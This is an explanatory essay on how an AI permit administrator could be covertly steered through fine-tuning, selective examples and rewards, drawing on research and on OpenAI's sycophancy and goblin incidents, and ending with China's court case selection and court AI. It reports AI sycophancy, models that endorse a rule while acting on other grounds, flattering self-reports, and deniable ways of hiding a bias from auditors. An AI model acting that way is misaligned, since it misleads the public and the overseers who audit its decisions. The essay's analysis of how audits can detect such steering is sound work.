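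An expert could try to confine the priority to one subject. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models and compared the activity of their neurons, the small computing units inside them. Some neurons differed between the versions on all subjects, and others on only one. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right across subjects. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other subjects by 20% on average, so most of it remained, and did not weaken the effect on the intended subject. A ruler who ordered this work would also need engineers to build politically opposed versions of the model, which would be hard to explain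 as routine maintenance.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* is a workshop paper that tested one fine-tuned GPT-4.1 per dataset, so its error margins cover variation between questions but not between training runs. Both it and Terry's experiment measured opinions, and neither asked a model to approve or refuse a permit application. A model that has become more sceptical of regulation might approve more borderline shops, or it might apply the building code as before and its new politics might show only in conversation.

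Existing tests of decisions can't fill the gap either. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which examines how models allocate resources, reports that earlier studies of demographic bias in such decisions reached contradictory results, even for the same models. One possible reason is that some studies had the model rate each candidate alone while others had it compare several. A permit office could therefore reach different conclusions about its model's fairness depending on whether it tested applications one at a time or side by side.

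## What models worked out from scattered training examples

Each of the economics answers that shifted GPT-4.1's politics argued for a view, so the model could learn that view from any one of them. A permit file records only one application and one decision, so a preference becomes visible only across hundreds of files. An AI administrator would have to infer that preference during training and apply it later, without the files in its prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, a term Terry traces to a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues.

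### A city identified by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) reported the founding experiment on inferring a fact that no single training example states. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned models on the distance and direction between each coded city and known ones. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. They left out known cities within 2,000 km, which would have made the task too easy, and added random errors of up to 200 km. A single distance fits a ring of places on the globe, but the examples together were enough to identify City 50337 as Paris.

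The team trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 25,225 examples each, about 5,000 per city. When asked to name the city behind a code, the models were right 56% of the time on average. They also gave the correct local dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing, when the four wrong options came from nearby countries. No training example mentioned food, so the models must have combined the location they inferred with knowledge from pretraining.

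That knowledge could also mislead them. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even if the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. For this reason, they used only very well-known cities in the main experiment, and the 56% result applies to favourable cases. A permit model might similarly learn to help the whole governing party when the ruler wanted to help only one faction, because its pretraining text mentions the party far more often than the faction.

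The models also had a hint about what kind of answer to look for, because their system prompt explained that a GPS company had given cities around the world unique codes. A ruler who wanted deniability could hardly give the permit model a similar hint by telling it that some applicants belonged to a group it should identify.

### Coins, functions and examples without labels

In another of the team's tasks, each example reported a single flip of a coin with a made-up name. Some coins were fair, and others favoured one side 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the model being trained. Telling 70% from 80% with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked whether the bias was 70% or 80%, every model leaned towards 80%, but the models trained on 80% leaned further. From this difference, the researchers correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, although an individual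 model's answer was unreliable.

The models also exaggerated what they had learned. When a coin landed heads 80% of the time, they gave heads a probability of more than 90%, and the researchers do not know why. If training on permit files had the same effect, a model that saw a 90% approval rate for party-backed applicants might approve nearly all of them, and an outsider would notice that more easily.

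A third task used arithmetic. The models saw inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. After 96,000 examples, they could write out the definitions of most of the simple functions. They struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition, and their success on simple ones was uneven. They could define x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5.

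In these tasks, the model could tell from a name which examples belonged together. In a further task, the researchers removed the names and mixed the outputs of two functions without indicating that there were two. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but when asked to pick out the two functions, they did only somewhat better than the baseline and still poorly. A permit archive resembles this task more than the others, because nobody labels the files that show favouritism. A model trained on the archive could therefore reproduce the favouritism without being able to identify it.

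GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. On three of these, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage came from what it could do with the information afterwards. The researchers still judged the ability unreliable, especially for complex structures, and doubted that models of the time could use it in situations that matter for safety.

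The researchers also tried putting up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 did worse this way on every task, and on the cities and coins it did no better than the baseline. This suggests that a permit office would convey a hidden pattern more effectively by training its model on thousands of precedents than by having it look up a few curated ones for each file. But the researchers did not let GPT-3.5 reason step by step about the examples, and a current model that did so might find the pattern.

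### Asking a model what it has learned

A model that can name a hidden city might also be able to name a habit it acquired in training. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), using training examples that did not describe the habits. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

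Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on smaller models with downloadable weights. They made a very small adjustment to a single layer of each model, then classified all of one model's answers about risk and 85% of another's answers about insecure code as self-aware. But some of their questions revealed much of what the model was supposed to work out. In one, they told the model that researchers had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way. An investigator at the permit office could ask such a pointed question only if they already suspected party favouritism.

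Researchers disagree about what these answers show. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that a model needs privileged access to its own internals to give them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, allow for the simpler explanation that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself a risk-taker. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, and the patterns for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated. These results fit the simpler explanation at least as well as they fit a general ability to look inward.

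Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, gave each one random weights for five features of a purchase, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and might care a lot about ceiling height and little about floor area. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights. When GPT-4o later reported how heavily it weighed each feature on a character's behalf, its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices, compared with 0.10 for the original model. The reports were therefore informative but far from exact, accounting for about 29% of the variation (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The model was also describing characters it had learned to imitate, which is not quite the same as describing itself.

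Models are much worse at describing behaviour that nobody has just trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, and whether the model could predict the academic subjects on which it did so most. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject. Across the evaluations, the average correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but reached 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller models did. Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers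 more flattering, and they put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because the earlier experiments gave a model one strong new habit and then asked about it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) likewise found that GPT-4.1 rated itself as more harmful after harmful fine-tuning and less so after corrective training. A permit model with a slight bias in borderline cases has a weaker habit than any of these. If someone asked whether it favoured party members, it would probably say no whether or not it did, as almost any AI system would. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned so that auditors can use the reports, calls their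 ability to do this without such training unreliable.

### When the ruler's views are already public

If the ruler's speeches were in the permit model's pretraining text, it might connect a pattern in the files with a preference stated there.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for a set of observations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words beginning with vowels. The descriptions contained no sample replies. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which it appeared to have replied in one of these styles, and asked for its name.

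After seeing one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It already did so 49% of the time with no replies, so the replies strengthened an existing tendency. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini could identify Albatross or Axolotl in this way, and GPT-4o mini could not identify Pangolin either.

The descriptions did help GPT-4o learn a behaviour faster. The team trained it in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. Half the words in its replies began with vowels after four stages if it had first been trained on the descriptions of Axolotl, and after seven if it had not. This is weak evidence from one behaviour in one model, but it suggests that a ruler with well-known loyalties might need fewer slanted training files to instil them in an AI.

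### Two rules that fit the same files

The examples may also fit more than one preference. Suppose the governing party is strong in the capital and weak in the provinces, and the permit office trains its model on 1,000 borderline decisions. "Favour party members" and "favour the capital" predict the same outcome for 998 of them. The other two are approvals of party-backed applicants in the provinces.

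Officers are not perfectly consistent, so this calculation assumes a probability of 0.9 that each decision matches the rule they follow. When the rules agree, a decision is equally likely under both and gives no evidence about which one the officers followed. Approving a party-backed applicant from the provinces has a probability of 0.9 under the party rule and 0.1 under the capital rule, which favours the party rule by 9 to 1. Two such approvals favour it by 9 × 9, or 81 to 1.

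Which rule is more likely also depends on how plausible each was beforehand. The address is on every form, while party ties have to be worked out from a list of local associations, so a model might start out strongly favouring the capital rule. If it starts at 100 to 1, the odds after all 1,000 files are still 100 to 81 in favour of the capital, a probability of about 55%. A third approval of the same kind would shift the odds to 729 to 100 in favour of the party.

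The ruler could add more separating cases to the training set, but these would be its most incriminating files. An investigator who looked only at the provincial cases would see party-backed applicants succeed where similar applicants failed. Without those files, the ruler could say that the office had wanted to help the capital, and no one could disprove this from the data.

Real training does not weigh rules against each other in this way. For instance, a second pass over the same files changes the model again, although an ideal reasoner would learn nothing new from it. Chance also affects the result. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training five copies of an early language model and fine-tuning each 20 times, changing only the random seeds. The seed affected how the models behaved on stress tests, which check whether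 a model relies on shortcuts. Two permit offices with the same files could therefore get models that follow different rules.

### Shipping crews and 164 decisive cases

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the permit example on newer models. They invented a shipping business in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can choose the cheapest crews or follow a Charter that gives priority to the qualified crews with the fewest runs that year, regardless of price.

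The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of invented documents. One copy's documents described clerks who followed the Charter, and another's described clerks who sought profit. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the two rules always led to the same choice of crew. When the team tested them on cases where the rules led to different choices, the first copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Since the demonstrations were the same, the difference came from the earlier documents.

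The team then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases that contradicted the documents. The first copy's rate of following the Charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second copy's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. By the permit example's arithmetic, 164 separating cases on one side would convince an ideal reasoner, yet the second copy still chose the cheapest crew almost half the time. Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, so the exact figures could change with another run, but a small share of conflicting cases also had a large effect on other models.

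A ruler could exploit this by slipping a few telling decisions into an otherwise ordinary archive. A model could also pick up a bias by accident. If 2% of the old permit decisions came from an officer who took bribes from developers, the model might learn to favour developers.

Talking to the model would not have revealed the change. The Charter-trained copy that now mostly chose the cheapest crew could still describe the Charter and endorsed it about as often as the copy that followed it. An official who interviewed a permit model like this could hear a sincere-sounding defence of the building code even though the model was deciding permits on other grounds.

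### Copying familiar decisions and extending the rule

In another version of the shipping experiment, every demonstration followed the Charter, but two of its seven clauses made no difference in any of them. The models learned to follow the other five almost perfectly, even without reading the Charter documents first. On the two missing clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 53% of the time after reading the documents and 19% of the time without them. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped less when they described the two clauses without worked examples.

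Training on demonstrations can weaken a rule that the demonstrations leave out. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained models on documents about it. They then trained the models on code that used four of the language's rules. The models followed those four rules more often, but followed four others less often than before.

A permit model trained on a few thousand slanted decisions would therefore probably copy the slant on similar applications. If the ruler's staff tested it on more files from the same archive, it would do well whether it had learned to favour the party, the capital or a particular letterhead. The ruler would have much less reason to expect the desired decisions on safety inspections or market leases. Even models that had read a written rule often failed to apply it where they had seen no demonstrations, and the permit model would have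 no such rule.

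## Traits that rewards produced at OpenAI: sycophancy and goblins

Rewards can instil a trait without any demonstrations, and sometimes without anyone noticing that the scores favour it. OpenAI has described this happening to its models twice, in 2025 and 2026. Neither case involved a government or a political aim, and OpenAI didn't want either trait, so the cases are evidence of how rewards work, not of how a ruler would use them.

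### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

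OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days before, in a shorter account called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

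An invented example shows how changing the weights could have this effect. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the reward, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, even though the individual scores haven't changed.

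OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' reaction. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well.

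By Sunday 27 April, early use had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the older version of GPT-4o on Monday. OpenAI's published model specification already discouraged sycophancy, so the rewards had pushed GPT-4o away from a written rule. A permit office could likewise publicly promise equal treatment while the rewards used to train its model pushed it to treat applicants unequally.

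### The model that kept mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes a reply to one user that said "ovens are filthy little goblins". In November 2025, OpenAI examined ChatGPT's verbal habits after complaints that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its responses asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

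After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked again and found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it: (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5).

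The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next. Investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI had wanted to encourage playfulness and had unintentionally favoured this form of it.

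The company applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthens the tic. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and on further investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

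OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders could not check it without the company's rewards and data. The parallel rise alone might have had another cause, but together with the comparison of scores it makes a convincing case that the reward was responsible.

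Outsiders did discover the written instruction that OpenAI had added to Codex as a remedy, which told GPT-5.5 never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The AI commentator Ethan Mollick, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, assumed from the instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. Wired reported on the instruction on Tuesday 28 April, according to Mother Jones, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. A ruler who used a line in the system prompt to restrain an overzealous permit model would risk revealing the model's training in the same way.

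### How a score reinforces a trait nobody chose

Reinforcement training makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely, and mentions of goblins can spread even if the scorer gives no credit for them. If the scorer rewards playfulness, and playful answers contain more goblins than dull ones, answers with goblins will score higher on average. Training acts on the whole answer, so it reinforces the joke, the goblin in it and anything else the high-scoring answers tend to share.

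Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this in mathematical form. In the usual idealised description, an answer *y* that had probability π(*y*) before training ends up with a probability proportional to

π(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where *r*(*y*) is its reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a share *p* of the original model's answers have some trait. When β is small, that share changes by approximately

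β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

A trait therefore spreads if the answers that have it score better, whatever the reason. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), weak training barely changes how often the trait appears if the model almost never or almost always shows it. The factor is 0.25 when *p* is one half but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. Stronger training can be less predictable, because a few rare answers with very high scores may come to dominate.

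Shapira and colleagues conclude that a bias must come from the reward, because optimisation can amplify it but does not create it. If the people who compare answers prefer those that repeat their own views, a reward learned from their choices can favour agreement over accuracy. In the team's experiments, gaps in reward that favoured agreement were common and caused the model's behaviour to drift in every configuration examined.

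In a permit office, this would affect borderline applications most. If a model approves nearly every faultless application and refuses nearly every dangerous one, its decisions in those cases vary too little for a reward to change them much. The same difference in reward would have a much larger effect on applications it approves about half the time. Any bias would therefore be concentrated in cases where the law leaves room for judgement, which are also the cases where individual decisions are easiest to defend.

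### A target for fewer complaints

Suppose the ministry tells the permit office to reduce "complaints of public concern". The model earns one point for a decision only if it draws no such complaint within 90 days. A complaint counts when a registered local association or a newspaper takes it up. The governing party runs several of the associations, and the ruler's friends own most of the newspapers. If the office lets a well-known critic open a bookshop, an association complains about the noise, but if the office refuses, only the critic complains, and the ministry files that as a private grievance.

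On borderline applications from critics, 30% of approvals and 5% of refusals draw a complaint that counts, so an approval earns an average reward of 0.70 and a refusal earns 0.95. For everyone else, the complaint rates are 4% and 5%, so the average rewards are 0.96 and 0.95. Suppose the model starts by approving half of the borderline applications in each group. With β set at 8 for illustration, the formula predicts that after training it will approve 12% of critics' borderline applications and 52% of everyone else's. To tell the groups apart, the model would need a clue to who the critics are, such as names that its pretraining text connects with the opposition.

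No one has written a rule about critics, and targets for complaints are common in offices. Neutral-looking measures have had similar effects in other automated systems. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) cites health care research in which using patients' past spending as a stand-in for their medical needs produced racial disparities in who received help.

The target could also hurt the ruler's friends. If the ruler's cousin applied to open a nightclub beside a school, even friendly newspapers might report the parents' anger, and the model would learn to refuse applications like his. Opposition groups that noticed the pattern could register associations and complain about every project the party supported. The ministry could exclude their complaints from the count, but it would then have to define whose complaints mattered, and that definition would start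 to look like the instruction the ruler had avoided writing.

### Political lean in reward models

Waiting 90 days for complaints is slow, so the office might use a reward model, which is trained on past comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the model's scores. If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73%. The office can then score any draft decision immediately, but the scores may reflect political leanings that nobody at the office specified.

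*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Their developers had trained them on people's general preferences, so the raters' own politics could have caused the difference.

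The team therefore trained 12 reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. The training data covered material such as science questions and everyday facts, and the team removed the little political content they found. Eleven of the 12 still favoured left-leaning statements. The lean varied by topic, and on taxation the reward models preferred right-leaning statements. Differences in writing style seemed likely to explain the lean for only one of the four datasets, and Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. A language model wrote the political statements used to test the reward models, and those statements mainly reflected American politics.

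*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) later compared seven reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. The models most closely matched people from the South who had less formal education, and were a poorer match for people with more extreme ideologies. This pattern does not look like a simple lean to the left. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models, and prompting for a particular group's view hardly improved the match. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so newer models may differ.

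The two methods also measure different things. Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of one-sided statements, while Elle compared the distribution of a model's scores across the possible answers with the distribution of a group's answers. A reward model with weak preferences would spread its scores evenly, so it could resemble whichever group was most divided, regardless of that group's politics.

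Some leanings come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and friendship. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap narrowed during training, but closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In reward models that another team had trained by a different method, the gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

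These are broad values rather than party loyalties, but the finding would give a ruler another excuse. The ministry could blame a slanted reward on the foreign company that built the underlying model. An investigator with the ministry's comparison data could test that excuse by using the data to train a reward model from a different underlying model.

A designer can also set a political lean on purpose. Gaebler and colleagues derived 89 readable criteria, most of them unrelated to politics, from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and built a reward from them. They raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and fine-tuned three models on the answers that then scored highest. All three moved to the right, even on political topics the team had left out of training.

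That method would be awkward for a ruler, because anyone who opened the file would see a number beside the words "conservative argument". An ordinary reward model has no such labels. When the team trained reward models on preferences with a deliberate gender bias, the ordinary models largely reproduced the bias, while the readable ones passed on much less of it. A ruler who wanted deniability would probably choose an ordinary model and instill the priority through the raters' choices.

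### Rerunning the reward

By using a complaints target, the ruler can describe the whole scheme as performance management. OpenAI's two accidents make this excuse more believable because they show that a well-meant reward can produce a trait its designers did not expect. The trait may also outlast the reward if the permit office trains its next model on the old one's decisions, as OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on text full of goblins. An auditor who examined only the current reward might then find nothing wrong with it.

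But a reward is a formula or a model that an investigator can rerun if the office has kept it. The investigator could use it to score approvals and refusals for critics and for otherwise similar applicants, much as OpenAI compared answers with and without creatures. If the office had rewarded the model based on actual complaints, the investigator could recount them under another definition of public concern. If the penalty for approving critics disappeared when complaints from party-run associations were excluded, the original definition probably caused it.

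An investigator without the reward might still recover part of it. The formula that predicts a trained model's probabilities also works in reverse. Up to a constant for each prompt, an answer's reward is proportional to

log(probability after training ÷ probability before training).

Christian and colleagues tested several measures of this kind by fine-tuning a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority. The measure that gave more weight to words the models were likely to use was best at recovering those ten. An investigator applying it to permit decisions would need both versions of the model and access to their probabilities, and the decisions are far longer than single words.

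All these tests depend on someone suspecting the right thing. Goblins were easy to search for and funny enough that employees reported them, yet months passed between the first count and the discovery of the cause. Refusals of critics would be harder to find because they would contain the same phrases as any other refusals. Even if an investigator found that the reward penalised approvals for critics, the reward alone would not show whether the ruler had known, but the ministry's response to the finding might. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within four days of releasing it. If a ministry learned of the penalty and kept the reward anyway, it could no longer call the effect an accident.

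## China's courts and the selection of guiding cases

Someone can steer a model without designing a reward or inventing examples by choosing which real decisions it learns from. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, already selects past judgments for judges to follow, and the same material goes into court software. The court does this openly, with the stated aim of having judges decide similar cases alike, so this is not an unstated priority. But the selection applies nationwide, and researchers have tried to work out what is missing from the public record behind it.

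### How a judgment becomes a model for others

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, precedents bind later judges, and in principle any judgment can become a precedent. China does not formally recognise precedents as a source of law. In its provisions on guiding cases, the Supreme People's Court (2010) gave itself the sole power to choose and issue cases that guide every court in the country. According to China Justice Observer, lower courts recommend candidates upwards, level by level, and the top court picks from them.

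China's Supreme People's Court selects very few guiding cases. In 2025 it issued 20, while Chinese courts completed 36.2 million cases, according to Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*. If a new case resembles a guiding case in its basic facts and applicable law, the judge should refer to the guiding case's "Main Points of the Adjudication", an edited summary. *应当参照*, a Chinese article on the phrase "should refer to", interprets this as a conditional duty that lets judges adapt the outcome where the two cases differ.

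The People's Court Case Database, which opened in February 2024, offers many more examples. It started with 3,711 cases, according to Mondaq's *The People's Court Case Database Is Open to the Public*, and appears to have passed 5,300 by the end of 2025. It contains the guiding cases and a new, lower-ranking type called reference cases. Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, prefers to guide lower courts with cases instead of large numbers of policy documents. Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (2024) connects this preference with Xi Jinping's remark that "one case is better than a dozen documents". Cases might also appeal to a ruler who wanted to promote a priority without stating it in a document.

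Lower courts, universities and members of the public can recommend a judgment for the database. Judges in the relevant division of the Supreme People's Court then review its application of the law, its reasoning and its "value orientation". If they approve, the case goes to a senior leader and to the court's Research Office, which reviews format and substance. The Supreme People's Court can later delete a case it no longer considers appropriate.

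A political preference could enter most easily through the review of value orientation, because the phrase is broad enough to justify rejecting a legally sound judgment. The database should also generally include no more than two reference cases on the same legal issue, according to the articles translated by Wininger (2024) in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*. If judges have answered a question in three ways, at least one of those answers will usually be missing from the database.

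### What judges have to do with the cases

Judges hearing a case must search the database and refer to similar cases when they decide. They may draw on the reasoning of a reference case, but they can't use it as the legal basis for a judgment. If a prosecutor or a party cites a case from the database, the court has to respond in its written reasons. Otherwise, Finder concludes, a judge can apparently use a reference case without citing it. Two judges could therefore follow the same reference case, and neither judgment would show its influence.

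Judges have a career incentive to comply. Using the database counts towards their evaluations. Reversals by higher courts also count against them, which strongly encourages them to follow precedent, according to *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025). Finder asked a small, unscientific sample of experienced judges in major cities about the database, and all said they would consult it. Several thought it had too few cases. One complained that the editors had left out too many facts, as well as the parties' names and case numbers, which made the original judgment hard to find.

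Before the database existed, Chinese lawyers and judges had begun to find precedents for themselves among the millions of judgments online. Gu Peidong (2018), in *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应*, wrote that each side had a selfish reason to look for helpful cases, and argued that this competition improved the application of the law. It also guards against a biased selection, because a lawyer can show the judge a case that the other side would rather leave out, as long as the lawyer is able to find it.

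### A public record that shrank

Since 2014 the Supreme People's Court has required courts to post most of their judgments on a website called China Judgments Online. The site gained 19.2 million documents in 2020, 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in most of 2023, according to the court's figures in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023). The number partly recovered to almost 11 million in 2025. Courts have also removed judgments after posting them. Xie's *Millions of court rulings removed from official Chinese database* reported that about 11 million went offline in 2021 during what a notice on the site called a "migration".

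The decline was steepest in administrative cases, in which people sue the government. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) found that 556,353 administrative judgments from 2019 were available in October 2023, but only 854 from 2022. Over the same years, available criminal judgments fell by 88% and civil ones by 66%. When the Case Database opened four months after the October count, its edited selection included 405 administrative cases, nearly half as many as the public could see from all of 2022.

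The Supreme People's Court gave three reasons for publishing less. It said that users found the site hard to search, that publication had harmed people, including some who could not get another job after suing an employer, and that companies were copying judgments in bulk to build commercial products, including AI. *China's missing verdicts*, by the human rights campaign group Safeguard Defenders, puts more weight on politics and describes the removal of sensitive cases.

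Liebman and colleagues had kept their own copy of 42 million cases made public between 2014 and 2018, so they could identify criminal cases that later disappeared. They concluded that officials probably removed cases for several overlapping and often improvised reasons, such as protecting the courts' image or preventing copycat crimes. They also described a "sensitivity contagion", in which a few sensitive cases led officials to remove a whole category of mostly routine ones.

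The court's concerns about privacy and scraping are plausible, and the researchers found complaints about both. But neither concern explains well why lawsuits against the government almost disappeared while millions of civil judgments stayed online. Politics probably mattered more for those lawsuits, though that doesn't mean anyone planned the deletions as a whole. A month after defending the cuts, the court promised to publish all rulings that could warn or educate the public, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop*. The official applying that standard might decide that a judgment that embarrasses a ministry does neither.

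### Software that suggests cases and warns judges

Chinese courts have built several kinds of AI tools on this material. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes a national system that recommends similar past decisions and a platform in Jiangsu province that compares a judge's sentence with the sentence it predicted. If the two differ by more than a fixed amount, the platform issues a warning.

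In a hypothetical case, the software predicts a sentence of 24 months and the judge gives 36, a deviation of 50%. If the limit is 30%, the judge has to explain the sentence to a supervisor or reduce it to about 31 months. Many judges would reduce it to save trouble. If engineers later retrain the software on those sentences, it will learn from decisions that its own warnings influenced.

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court presented Faxin, a large language model for legal work. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) reports that the developers trained it on China Judgments Online, the Case Database, a legal reference service and an internal service that answers judges' questions. According to marketing material, Faxin "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". The Case Database makes up about one in 30,000 of the judgments in these sources, far below the 2% of decisive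 examples that changed the AI clerk in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment. The developers may have shown Faxin the selected cases more often or late in training, but they have not published such details.

Most figures on how courts use AI come from officials. The Hainan High People's Court reports that judgments take less than half as long to produce with its drafting system. According to a 2023 report on court technology that Sprick cites, over 97% of Chinese courts had systems that automatically suggest cases, 91% had sentencing tools and 98% used generative AI. The 98% figure seems remarkably high for 2023, and none of the three percentages shows how often judges followed the software.

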